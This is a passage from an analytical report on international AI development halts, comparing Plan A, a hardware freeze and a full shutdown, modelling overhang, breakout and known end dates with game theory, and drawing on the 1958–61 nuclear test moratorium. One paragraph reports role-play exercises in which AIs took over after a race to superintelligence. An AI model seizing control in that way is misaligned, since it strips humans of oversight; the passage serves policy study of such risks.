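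The safeguard seems strongest against an open attempt at world domination and weakest against a violation that many people consider reasonable. Kokotajlo describes such a violation. After several years of real progress on alignment, a president friendly to AI lets American companies begin the intelligence explosion because they believe they can do it safely. Other countries are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because people would have had years to study the problem and the remaining danger would look fairly small. His argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he names poor judgment by regulators as the project's greatest worry.

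### How likely the deal is to fail

In an August 2026 reply to its critics, the project estimated that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. It estimated a risk of about 20% that a secret project would overtake the other parties to the deal, or come close enough to force them to respond. It conceded that if nobody prepared to destroy the added compute, building it could easily make the world less safe than having no slowdown at all.

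If the chance of failure is the same every year, a 50% chance over a decade means about 6.7% a year. The deal would then have a 19% chance of failing in its first three years and a further 31% chance of failing in the next seven, so a failure would probably come after compute had grown a hundredfold.

A member of the project also estimated the chance of a great future: 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% under a crude slowdown that only caps compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgments. They can still show what the choice depends on. Let D be the chance of a good outcome without a deal and B the chance after a failed deal. If the deal has an even chance of lasting, and a 95% chance of a good outcome when it does, it improves the odds when

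0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × B > D, or B > 2D − 0.95.

With D at 20%, the deal is worth making even if every failure ends in disaster. With D at 50%, it is worth making if slightly more than 5% of failed deals end well. With D at 90%, which roughly matches Davidson's optimistic example, that share must exceed 85%. People who expect disaster without a deal can therefore accept a lot of overhang, while those who expect things to go fairly well have good reason to reject it. The calculation counts every serious decline as a failure, which makes the deal look worse, but it also assumes that every lasting deal is carried out well, which makes the deal look better.

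The project has also run about ten role-playing exercises about a US-China deal of this kind. They went better on average than its other exercises, but some failed badly. Kokotajlo says that in roughly two, the governments restricted compute without seeing what companies used it for. They kept cutting the amount, so researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence and the AIs took over. These outcomes are weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players and organisers invented them. But they show that a halt can end in a dangerous race even without a large build-up of chips, if nobody uses the time well.

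### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson would rather start with the opposite design. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, developers would have no large stock of new chips to race with. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so governments would have time to repair the agreement. Existing factories could resume making AI chips sooner, unless the deal also closed them.

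This design gives up the extra compute that developers could use for safer methods. They would probably reach neuralese earlier, when they had fewer chips for checking it. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and could do so with help from weaker AIs that are easier to understand. Kokotajlo objects that software improvements are hard to reverse, because once a company has found a better way to train AI, everyone's models can remain more capable from then on. He still called the proposal "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be very happy with it.

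Software is also harder to predict and regulate. A reader of Forethought's post asked what would happen if somebody found a kind of AI that learned from far less data and kept learning while in use. Capability could then jump without any new chips. To try to keep secret projects from benefiting, Davidson would improve security, favour methods that work only with a great deal of compute, and design software to run badly on other hardware.

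A freeze on chips could slow research on algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that strict limits on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The gain would be larger if new methods depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found past methods did, and smaller if they come mostly from data, as Patel and Han argue.

Davidson's best argument for starting with software is that governments could change their minds. If they found they could not align neuralese, they could begin building data centres, though this would take time. A government that starts with hardware and then finds it cannot monitor or destroy the chips would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

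A limited build-up might provide part of both benefits. A safe method that needs ten times the compute does not require 10,000 times as many chips. If governments allowed tenfold growth and then froze construction, a race after the halt collapsed would be about three to five times as fast, rather than 100 to 600 times. But they would give up some economic growth and much of the AI workforce that Plan A assigns to safety research.

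### Plan S and what each design leaves behind

Plan S is the project's name for shutting down AI development altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted an international agreement of this type. It would restrict large training runs, chips and research for as long as necessary, so much less overhang could accumulate than under Plan A.

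The designs would leave different conditions behind if they collapsed. The table shows speeds relative to a race at the start of the deal, accounting only for compute.

| Design | Compute available to race with | Methods and models available | Speed from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, new chips survive | 100× by 2033, 10,000× by 2040 | Published methods, including forbidden ones, and much stronger models | 10–25× in 2033, 100–600× in 2040 |
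| Plan A, new chips destroyed | About the level before the deal | The same methods, and any models that somebody saved | About the same |
| Software first, hardware frozen | About the starting level until factories deliver more | Better methods already in use, and stronger models | About the same at first |
| Plan S | The starting level or less, as old chips wear out | The old models, plus methods from any research that continued | About the same or slower |

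Even if the destruction succeeded, the world would not return to its position before Plan A. The published methods would still be known, and China would have caught up on algorithms. Under the software-first design, companies would already be using most of the new methods, so few would remain to be adopted all at once. But the companies would start the race with stronger models and therefore closer to superintelligence.

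Plan S would leave developers with the fewest resources for a race after the halt, but researchers may also learn the least under it. The project's main objection is that a shutdown would eventually fail and progress would resume at full speed. If developers returned with the old chips, the old models and no better understanding of alignment, the original danger would return roughly unchanged. This is the overhang argument's weak conclusion, while Plan A, with its new chips intact, risks the strong one. The project uses its 50% estimate to argue that Plan S is worse than Plan A, because a deal that may last only a decade should produce as much safety research as possible.

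The estimate may differ between designs. The project thinks Plan S would be less stable because it offers people few benefits that would win their support. Davidson thinks Plan A's large stock of chips would make the deal less stable, since each side would fear a sudden move by the other.

Nate Soares of MIRI rejects the assumption that expert-level AIs could solve alignment during the deal. He predicts in thezvi's survey that people and AIs working together would probably settle on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S.

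A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed a stronger version of Plan S, in which governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines needed to make advanced chips. He guessed that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. If so, no race would start immediately when the deal ended, and governments could use the delay to negotiate another deal. The reply was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would pose little threat to the large open projects of Plan A, but might overtake a world that had stopped AI development. Over a decade, it might make its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. The reader thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find such a project, and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would then bomb it.

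The choice between Plan A and Plan S therefore depends partly on how long a deal can last. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would see a strong case for something much closer to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep agreements stable for decades.

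## How a known end date changes conduct before it arrives

The dispute over Plan A is mostly about a deal that collapses without warning. When a halt expires on a known date, rivals may spend it getting ready to race, which is the problem in the fourth premise of the overhang argument.

A known end date may lead to three kinds of conduct. The first is breakout, in which one party resumes development before the agreed end, secretly or openly, while the others still hold back. The second is lawful preparation, in which a company orders chips, reserves data centres, collects training data, keeps its research team together and plans its first large run. The third is racing after the restrictions end, when each developer tries to get ahead of its rivals, perhaps by testing less.

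Breakout during the halt, lawful preparation for its end, and racing afterward need different remedies. Inspectors can look for a breakout, but a company that orders chips for the month after expiry has broken no rule for them to report. Limits on racing have to apply after the halt, when inspections may have ended. A known end date makes lawful preparation more attractive, but it can make a breakout in the last months less so.

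### When preparation pays

A small game with made-up numbers shows how the incentive to prepare works. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which goes to whichever advances first after the halt. Preparing costs 10. A developer that prepares alone wins 75% of the time. If both prepare or neither does, each wins half the time. When the halt is certain to end on the date, a developer can expect these payoffs:

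| | Rival prepares | Rival does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares | 50 − 10 = 40 | 75 − 10 = 65 |
| Developer does not prepare | 25 | 50 |

Preparing raises each side's expected payoff by 15 whatever its rival does, so both prepare and each expects 40. If neither had prepared, each would have had the same chance of winning but an expected payoff of 50. These payoffs leave out any danger that a faster race creates for everyone else.

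Now suppose the halt ends on the date only with probability p, and preparations are worthless if it continues. Preparing still raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, but only if the race takes place. The expected gain is therefore

25p − 10,

which is positive when p is above 40%. The rival's choice does not affect this threshold. The table applies it to three ways of ending a halt, with an illustrative probability for each.

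| How the halt ends | Chance that it ends at the time in question | Gain from preparing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date that few expect to change | 95% | 13.75 | Both prepare |
| At a review where renewal is likely | 30% | −2.5 | Neither prepares |
| When a condition is met, which could happen in any year | 10% a year | −7.5 | Neither prepares |

Uncertainty about when the halt will end seems to discourage preparation only if preparations go stale quickly. If they stay useful through two reviews, each with a 30% chance of ending the halt, there is a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) that the halt ends at one of them, which makes preparing worthwhile again. If the halt instead ends when a condition is met, and that condition has a 10% chance of being met each year, preparations that last five years have a 41% chance of being useful, which is just enough to make them worthwhile.

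If the halt is likely to be renewed, that therefore discourages short-lived preparations, such as keeping a team in practice for very large training runs, more than durable ones. A set of graded solutions for training, or a site with a power connection, may keep much of its value for years. Chips lose value faster, but their owners can earn money from customers in the meantime. If that income covers half the cost of preparing, the threshold falls from 40% to 20%.

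The incentive to prepare also depends on how much an early start helps. If a developer that prepares alone wins only 60% of the time, preparing can at best break even, because the extra chance of winning is worth at most 10. The fourth premise is therefore weaker if an unprepared developer can catch up quickly, or if a shortage that nobody can prepare for holds everyone back.

A halt that ends when a condition is met can also come to have a known end date. If developers must pass published safety tests before resuming, rivals can follow the results and start preparing once success looks likely. If a government gives six months' notice of the restart, the date is fixed, and there is enough time to buy chips but not to build a large data centre.

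### Backward induction

Besides preparing for the race that would follow a halt, the parties must keep deciding whether to obey it. Economists study such choices with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a better result in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game has no known end, a player may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate later.

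A known last round removes this fear of retaliation one round at a time. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, because both will defect in the last round anyway. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. For a halt with a fixed end date, it predicts that the parties will break the agreement on the first day.

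In experiments, people often cooperate for many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma even when they know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how this can happen even if both players are rational. Suppose one player believes there is a small chance, δ, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. The other player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat even if free to defect. A single defection would reveal that freedom and end cooperation for good, and while many rounds remain, the player would lose more from this than they would gain by defecting.

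Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Let mutual cooperation pay 1 to each player and mutual defection 0, and let a lone defector receive a while the other player receives b. Leaving aside equilibria that are worse for the players than another available one, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

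rounds remain. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and δ is 10%, the formula gives 73 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, cooperation would last for at least the first 927. In a game of 50 rounds, the result guarantees nothing. The formula is cautious, however. When the other player is certain to use tit-for-tat, it still allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a rational opponent would defect only in the final one.

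A five-year halt with one inspection a year gives each party only five chances to see what the other has done and respond. Continuous monitoring would give them many more. The proof therefore gives more reason for optimism about a halt in which violations are detected quickly than about one that lasts a long time.

Slight doubt about the end date can also help sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is possible even when both players know the number of rounds to within one and almost always know it exactly, because neither can be completely sure what the other knows. A small chance that the halt will be renewed might create similar doubt, but the proof shows only that players could cooperate, not that they would.

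### Experiments with known and random endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games with known and random endings. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for small sums against anonymous partners. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, the players knew the number of rounds, which matched the average length of the random games. The table gives the share of players who cooperated once they had played three games under the same rule.

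| Length of the game | Round | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds on average | First | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| 2 rounds on average | Second | 26.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 rounds on average | First | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 4 rounds on average | Fourth | 34.6% | 10.6% |

Players who knew when the game would end cooperated less from the first round, even though both groups could expect the same number of rounds to come. By the last round, their cooperation had fallen to about the level of games played only once. In randomly ending games with an even chance of continuing after each round, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds if the payoffs made lasting cooperation an equilibrium, and in only 3% if they did not. An uncertain end date may therefore do little to sustain a halt if the gain from breaking it is large enough.

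*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) examines how behaviour before a known ending changes with experience. It reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner drawn at random for each game. Because every game had a known last round, the study cannot show how players would have behaved if the ending had been random.

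In Embrey and colleagues' eight-round version with a mild temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Players increasingly planned to cooperate as long as their partner did, then defect from a chosen round onwards. Cooperation began to break down earlier, by about one round for every ten games. Backward induction predicts movement in this direction, but the change was slow. When they simulated 1,000 games using a model of how each player learned, first-round cooperation in this version could still exceed 80%.

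They also found that the number of rounds mattered mainly because it changed what players could gain from cooperation. Their measure is the lowest chance a player must give to the partner being a conditional cooperator (one who keeps cooperating until somebody defects) for it to be worth starting the same way. Applying their formula to the four versions of the game gives the following results:

| Version of the game | Lowest chance needed | First-round cooperation in later games |
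|---|---|---|
| 8 rounds, mild temptation | 19% | 88% |
| 8 rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 57% |
| 4 rounds, mild temptation | 41% | 45% |
| 4 rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 20% |

The two middle versions have the same threshold, but one game is twice as long as the other. The difference between their cooperation rates was not statistically significant. This suggests that, for a halt, reducing the gain from cheating could do as much good as setting a later end date.

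Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the explanation by Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. In their ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Players also seem to anticipate the effect of a known ending. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' predictions were generally accurate, and they changed differently over the course of a game depending on whether it had a known ending.

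The strongest counter-evidence comes from games in which players can respond to each other almost at once. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which players could switch between cooperation and defection about six times a second. In games lasting 20 seconds on average, players cooperated 63% of the time with a known ending and 52% with a random one. In games lasting 60 seconds, the rates were 66% and 67%. Cooperation still collapsed before a known ending, but it collapsed later as players gained experience. In the longer games, the collapse moved from about 18 seconds before the end to about 7.

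Bigoni and colleagues argue that a defector has little time to profit when other players can respond quickly. They say cooperation was lower in short games with random endings because some of those games ended before players could learn that cooperation paid. They also cite an experiment by Normann and Wallace in which the ending rule made no significant difference after 22 rounds. A known ending is therefore most harmful when players have few rounds and respond slowly.

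Governments and AI companies differ from these students in ways that could make a halt more or less stable. In Dal Bó's experiment, a typical defection earned a player less than twenty cents, and the partner saw it immediately. A government that breaks a halt might gain a lasting military advantage before anyone notices, leaving its rivals no later round to retaliate. It also can't learn from thirty earlier halts. But governments can talk, pay for inspections, and retaliate in trade or other matters long after the halt has ended, so the expiry date is not the last round between them.

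The experiments support the claim that people become less willing to cooperate as a known end approaches, at least when they respond slowly. They do not show how large the effect would be for a halt. They are also more informative about breakout than about lawful preparation, because the players chose whether to cooperate, not whether to prepare for a later contest.

### How long an agreement can deter a breakout

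Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* focuses on response time. In his main example, two countries agree to a 36-month halt when the follower is six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which supplies 81% of its progress at first. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap with a leader that has stopped.

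If the follower breaks out, the response window is the time the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The window shrinks during the halt even if both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same, because compute keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the halt, 8.61 months if it broke out after one year, and 5.74 months after two.

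Gan then asks whether both countries would accept an agreement and keep it. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out and escapes a response gets 3.2, while one whose rival finds out in time gets 1.0, because the rival restarts and they race. Let w be the response window in months and m the monitoring intensity, defined as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breakout. The chance of escaping discovery within the window is e^(−mw), so compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

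e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or mw ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an intensity above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, deterring a breakout requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that level after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that date, but the monitoring would cost more than either country would accept.

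Changing the assumptions moves the date considerably:

| Version of the example | Last month in which both would accept and keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
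| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

A follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, mostly because it no longer depends on learning from the leader. Halving the cost of monitoring allows an agreement with such a follower to begin, but by Gan's formula it lasts only about five months. Cheap monitoring therefore matters most between close rivals.

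The monitoring in these calculations is just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. At the start of the main example, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. A government worried about a reckless or mistaken rival would want a much higher chance and would have to pay for it.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. He gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, and sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The first two values are not based on evidence. The result also changes if governments believe the risks are as high as in his main scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes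 a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

Gan also treats overtaking the halted leader as a strategic victory in itself. In his model, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader if the leader waits the full 36 months. Yet the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If victory meant finishing the takeoff first, the follower would gain nothing decisive from its breakout. So the danger of breakout in this example depends on whether a country could use a temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

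A fixed end date makes breakout less attractive in the last months of the halt. In month 31.8, the follower needs 4.2 months to catch up, and exactly 4.2 months of the halt remain. After that, the leader will lawfully restart before the follower can overtake it, so breakout no longer offers the gain that makes it attractive in Gan's game, which is overtaking a rival while it is paused. A late breakout could still narrow the gap and might bring some advantage, but Gan doesn't calculate payoffs for this period.

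At the original monitoring cost, this leaves a dangerous stretch between months 18.9 and 31.8. A shorter halt of just under 26 months would avoid it, because the scheduled restart would become close enough to protect the leader at about the time monitoring became too expensive. A halt of less than 12 months would never give the follower time to overtake, even without inspectors.

An open-ended halt gives rivals less reason to prepare for a particular day than a halt with a known end date, but it may always leave a secret project enough time to overtake those who comply. Removing the end date to discourage a restart race could therefore make breakout harder to deter.

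Lawful preparation for the restart can also make breakout more tempting. Countries in Gan's model do not choose how many chips to buy, but if they stockpiled chips, a secret project could use them before the halt ended. In the version where compute doubles every three months, the agreement fails eight months sooner, which gives an idea of the effect. If the halt instead discouraged investment, the response window would shrink more slowly and the agreement could last longer.

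### Whether a halt would have an end date

Supporters of a conditional halt object that no realistic halt would have a fixed length, and that one that ended before AI was safe to develop would have failed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a global moratorium that lasts until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades, and a company could hardly time its chip orders for a date that might be so far off.

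The objection is a good reason not to assume that every halt has a known end date, but some proposals do set a date or a minimum length, including the 2023 open letter, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, and Plan A. How much such a date encourages preparation depends on whether rivals expect governments to keep to it.

A halt can have a possible end date even if the agreement doesn't set one, because elections and the ends of presidential terms follow a calendar and treaties often include scheduled reviews. Suppose a candidate who promises to end the halt has a 50% chance of winning and, if elected, a 70% chance of keeping the promise. The chance that the halt ends after the election is then 35%, slightly too low to make preparation worthwhile in the simple game. If the candidate's chance of winning rises to 60%, the chance that the halt ends rises to 42%, and both developers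 prepare.

A lead in the polls usually becomes reliable only in the last months before a vote. By then it is too late to start building a large data centre, but developers can still buy chips, gather data and plan training runs. An election is therefore likely to encourage quick and cheap preparations, while a fixed date several years away gives investors time to build data centres. Supporters of a conditional halt can reasonably expect less preparation than under a fixed date, but only while rivals believe the next government will also respect the condition.

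## What happened when other temporary restraints ended

Governments and scientists have temporarily restrained other technologies. These cases can test the overhang argument by showing whether the parties prepared before the restraint ended and whether progress afterwards returned to its earlier trend.

### A search for overhang in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and summarised his answer as "No." He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress. Most came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mainly track a product's cost and output, and the rest came from 21 case studies of record performance. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a match only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law,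 had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the growth that followed. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The graph of optical cable capacity best fitted the pattern, but that pause had a technical cause. The late generation of cable needed three major design changes at once, when most needed only one. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods, because engineers exhausted one design before they developed the next.

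The land speed record is the only case where a pause with an outside cause led to faster growth. Drivers raised the record steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. They set one new record in 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They almost reached the old trend before progress paused again.

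This is a real but small case of overhang. Nobody spent more than tens of millions of dollars on a record car, so jet engines were on the market for several years before anyone used them on land. AI companies with a stock of new chips would be unlikely to wait that long.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, and producers abroad kept working, so distillers might have restarted at much lower cost. He found no usable cost data. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly, but taxes and changed habits also affect how much people drink.

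He gives several reasons why overhang is rare. Legislators seldom lift a ban completely, because when the ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that passed it still exists and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled staff. And if the restrained industry is a major buyer of its main input, a ban slows the development of that input too. Engine makers were unaffected when racing stopped, because record cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips.

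One reader of the AI Impacts survey objected that the comparison with other technologies may fail because the obstacle in AI might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier work pauses. In many other fields, the obstacle is research on the technology itself, which stops during a ban. If inference keeps chip orders going, as seems likely, AI would fall somewhere between record cars and an industry whose suppliers lose their orders when it halts.

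The survey's hundreds of graphs without overhang are also weak evidence about halts if hardly any of those technologies went through one. The relevant cases are pauses imposed from outside that ended completely while the main input kept improving, and Heninger discusses only two that might qualify. One showed partial catch-up growth, and there isn't enough data to judge the other. His survey gives good reason to doubt that overhang is the normal result of a pause, but it cannot show that overhang is unlikely when those conditions hold.

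Heninger calls overhang plausible and worth considering, but thinks AI development would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly, if the ban ended at all. He cites nuclear power, which got steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold cut implied by extending the old trend to the present. However, reactor builders lost much of their workforce and supply chain as well as their permits, while a halt to AI training could leave the workforce and supply chain largely intact.

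In each of the four cases below, governments or scientists knowingly held back something dangerous. These well-known cases were chosen because they resemble an AI halt, so they can show what may happen when a restraint ends but not how often.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says all three countries fitted in last-minute tests before the talks. Setting a start date for a restraint can evidently cause a rush, just as setting an end date can.

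The moratorium rested on separate pledges, without inspectors or a treaty, and its legal basis soon weakened. Soviet tests continued until 3 November. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an American account of both sides' pledges, reports that Eisenhower said these tests had freed the United States from its pledge, but that he continued the suspension "for the time being". In December 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had made no pledge, began testing in 1960, and the Soviet government warned that more French tests might lead it to resume. Each side therefore had reason to think the moratorium could end in any year.

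The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, while negotiators were still meeting in Geneva, but it had begun preparing long before. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005) drew on Russian publications from after the Cold War for *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*. They found that during the moratorium Soviet crews built a large area for very powerful explosions on Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands.

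The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) from 22 November records a briefing by Herbert Scoville on intelligence about the tests. He thought that Soviet staff had worked vigorously on designs since 1958, begun arranging supplies in the spring of 1961, and started the main build-up in the north in July.

Soviet preparations for nuclear testing began before the leaders decided to test. A US intelligence estimate of 7 September, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), put the decision in late July, after many months of work at the test sites in case tests were needed. It described the military's wish to test missile defences as a growing motive and the Berlin crisis as a major reason for the timing. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had expected in early 1961 that the United States would resume first and take the blame.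 The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* also dates the decision to July. Nikita Khrushchev announced his decision at a meeting in the Kremlin, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected.

A government can thus prepare for a restart without intending to cause one, and those preparations then make it easier to choose a restart in a political crisis. In the simple game of preparation described earlier, the chance that a halt ends was fixed, but in 1961 each side's readiness and its guess about the other's plans probably raised that chance.

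**The size of the restart.** The Soviet Union set off 45 nuclear explosions in 65 days when it resumed testing, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The book is the official history of the resumption, written by William Ogle, a physicist who helped direct American tests from 1945 onwards. Fourteen of the Soviet explosions were above a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. They included the largest bomb ever exploded, which Khalturin and colleagues put at 58 megatons, although the figure in official Russian publications is 50.

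The table combines yearly totals from the Arms Control Association with the yields that Khalturin and colleagues give for atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya. The association's Soviet total for 1961 is higher than the count in Ogle's foreword, probably because the association used later records.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Yield at Novaya Zemlya, in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 4.5 |
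| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 132.7 |

At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last 16 months of that period, so by this measure it caught up completely. The United States carried out 106, about a third of the 308 that its 1958 rate implies. The rush before the moratorium inflated the 1958 figures, but the two countries still differ if the baseline is the average of 1957 and 1958. The Soviet total is then 38% above what that baseline implies, and the American total is about half.

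The number of explosions is only a rough measure of progress in weapons. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said at the November meeting that the Soviet Union seemed to have caught up in some areas of thermonuclear technology and perhaps moved ahead. President John F. Kennedy was more cautious in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address to the nation in March. He said that the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but had supplied data that its laboratories could work from for two or three years. According to the earlier intelligence estimate, it was also very unlikely that new designs would become usable weapons within months. Experiments therefore proceeded very quickly after the restart, but military power grew more slowly.

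Scoville believed that Soviet scientists had tested everything they had and would need at least six to nine months to have anything new to test. Their next series at Novaya Zemlya began the following August, about nine months after the first one ended. This timing fits the idea of overhang as a stock that developers use up in a burst. But the first series also gave the designers results to build on, and the second series was larger.

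In a letter to Kennedy on 29 November 1961, which the State Department published with the memorandum, Seaborg explained that weapons research normally ran in cycles of about a year. Scientists tested a device, compared the results with theory and designed the next one. During the moratorium, American scientists had taken the results of the last series about as far as they safely could, and in most areas they needed new tests to make further substantial progress.

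The laboratories and the Defense Department proposed 49 atmospheric tests for the spring of 1962, and Seaborg's committee recommended at least 27. Designs and plans had accumulated without the knowledge needed to choose among them. A cap on large training runs might have a similar effect if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale.

### The American decision to stay ready

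The United States had prepared far less than the Soviet Union and had dismantled most of its testing equipment and support organisation in Nevada and the Pacific. The foreword to Ogle calls the return to testing technically agonising and very costly. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in the middle of the month. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November, and the series was due to begin in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. By comparison, the slow restart in Gan's breakout model takes only two months.

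The Soviet Union could hide its preparations, which explains part of the difference. In October 1961, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that officials should have asked for authority to prepare six or eight months earlier. But he and Seaborg both thought other countries would find out if the United States prepared, and Seaborg added that the world would treat known preparations as a resumption of testing. The uninspected halt therefore favoured the more secretive side, even though both could legally prepare.

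In November the officials looked for a way for a treaty to forbid preparations and found none. Someone suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg did not think this feasible, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that a country would struggle to prepare for something it had promised not to do. In his March address Kennedy ruled out another uninspected moratorium. He argued that top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break its word.

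Yet in September 1963, he promised this kind of readiness. The three powers had by then signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win over the Senate, Kennedy (1963) promised in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* to "maintain a posture of readiness" to resume the banned tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* traces the promise to four conditions, known as safeguards, that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set for supporting the treaty. Safeguard C required the facilities and resources to restart atmospheric tests promptly. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020) attributes the safeguards to the surprise of 1961.

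The change since the March address was probably in the scope of the ban. The treaty left underground testing legal, so the laboratories had real work that kept their staff together. A cap on only the largest training runs would likewise leave AI companies with enough real work to keep their staff, but a halt to all capability research would recreate the problem Kennedy described.

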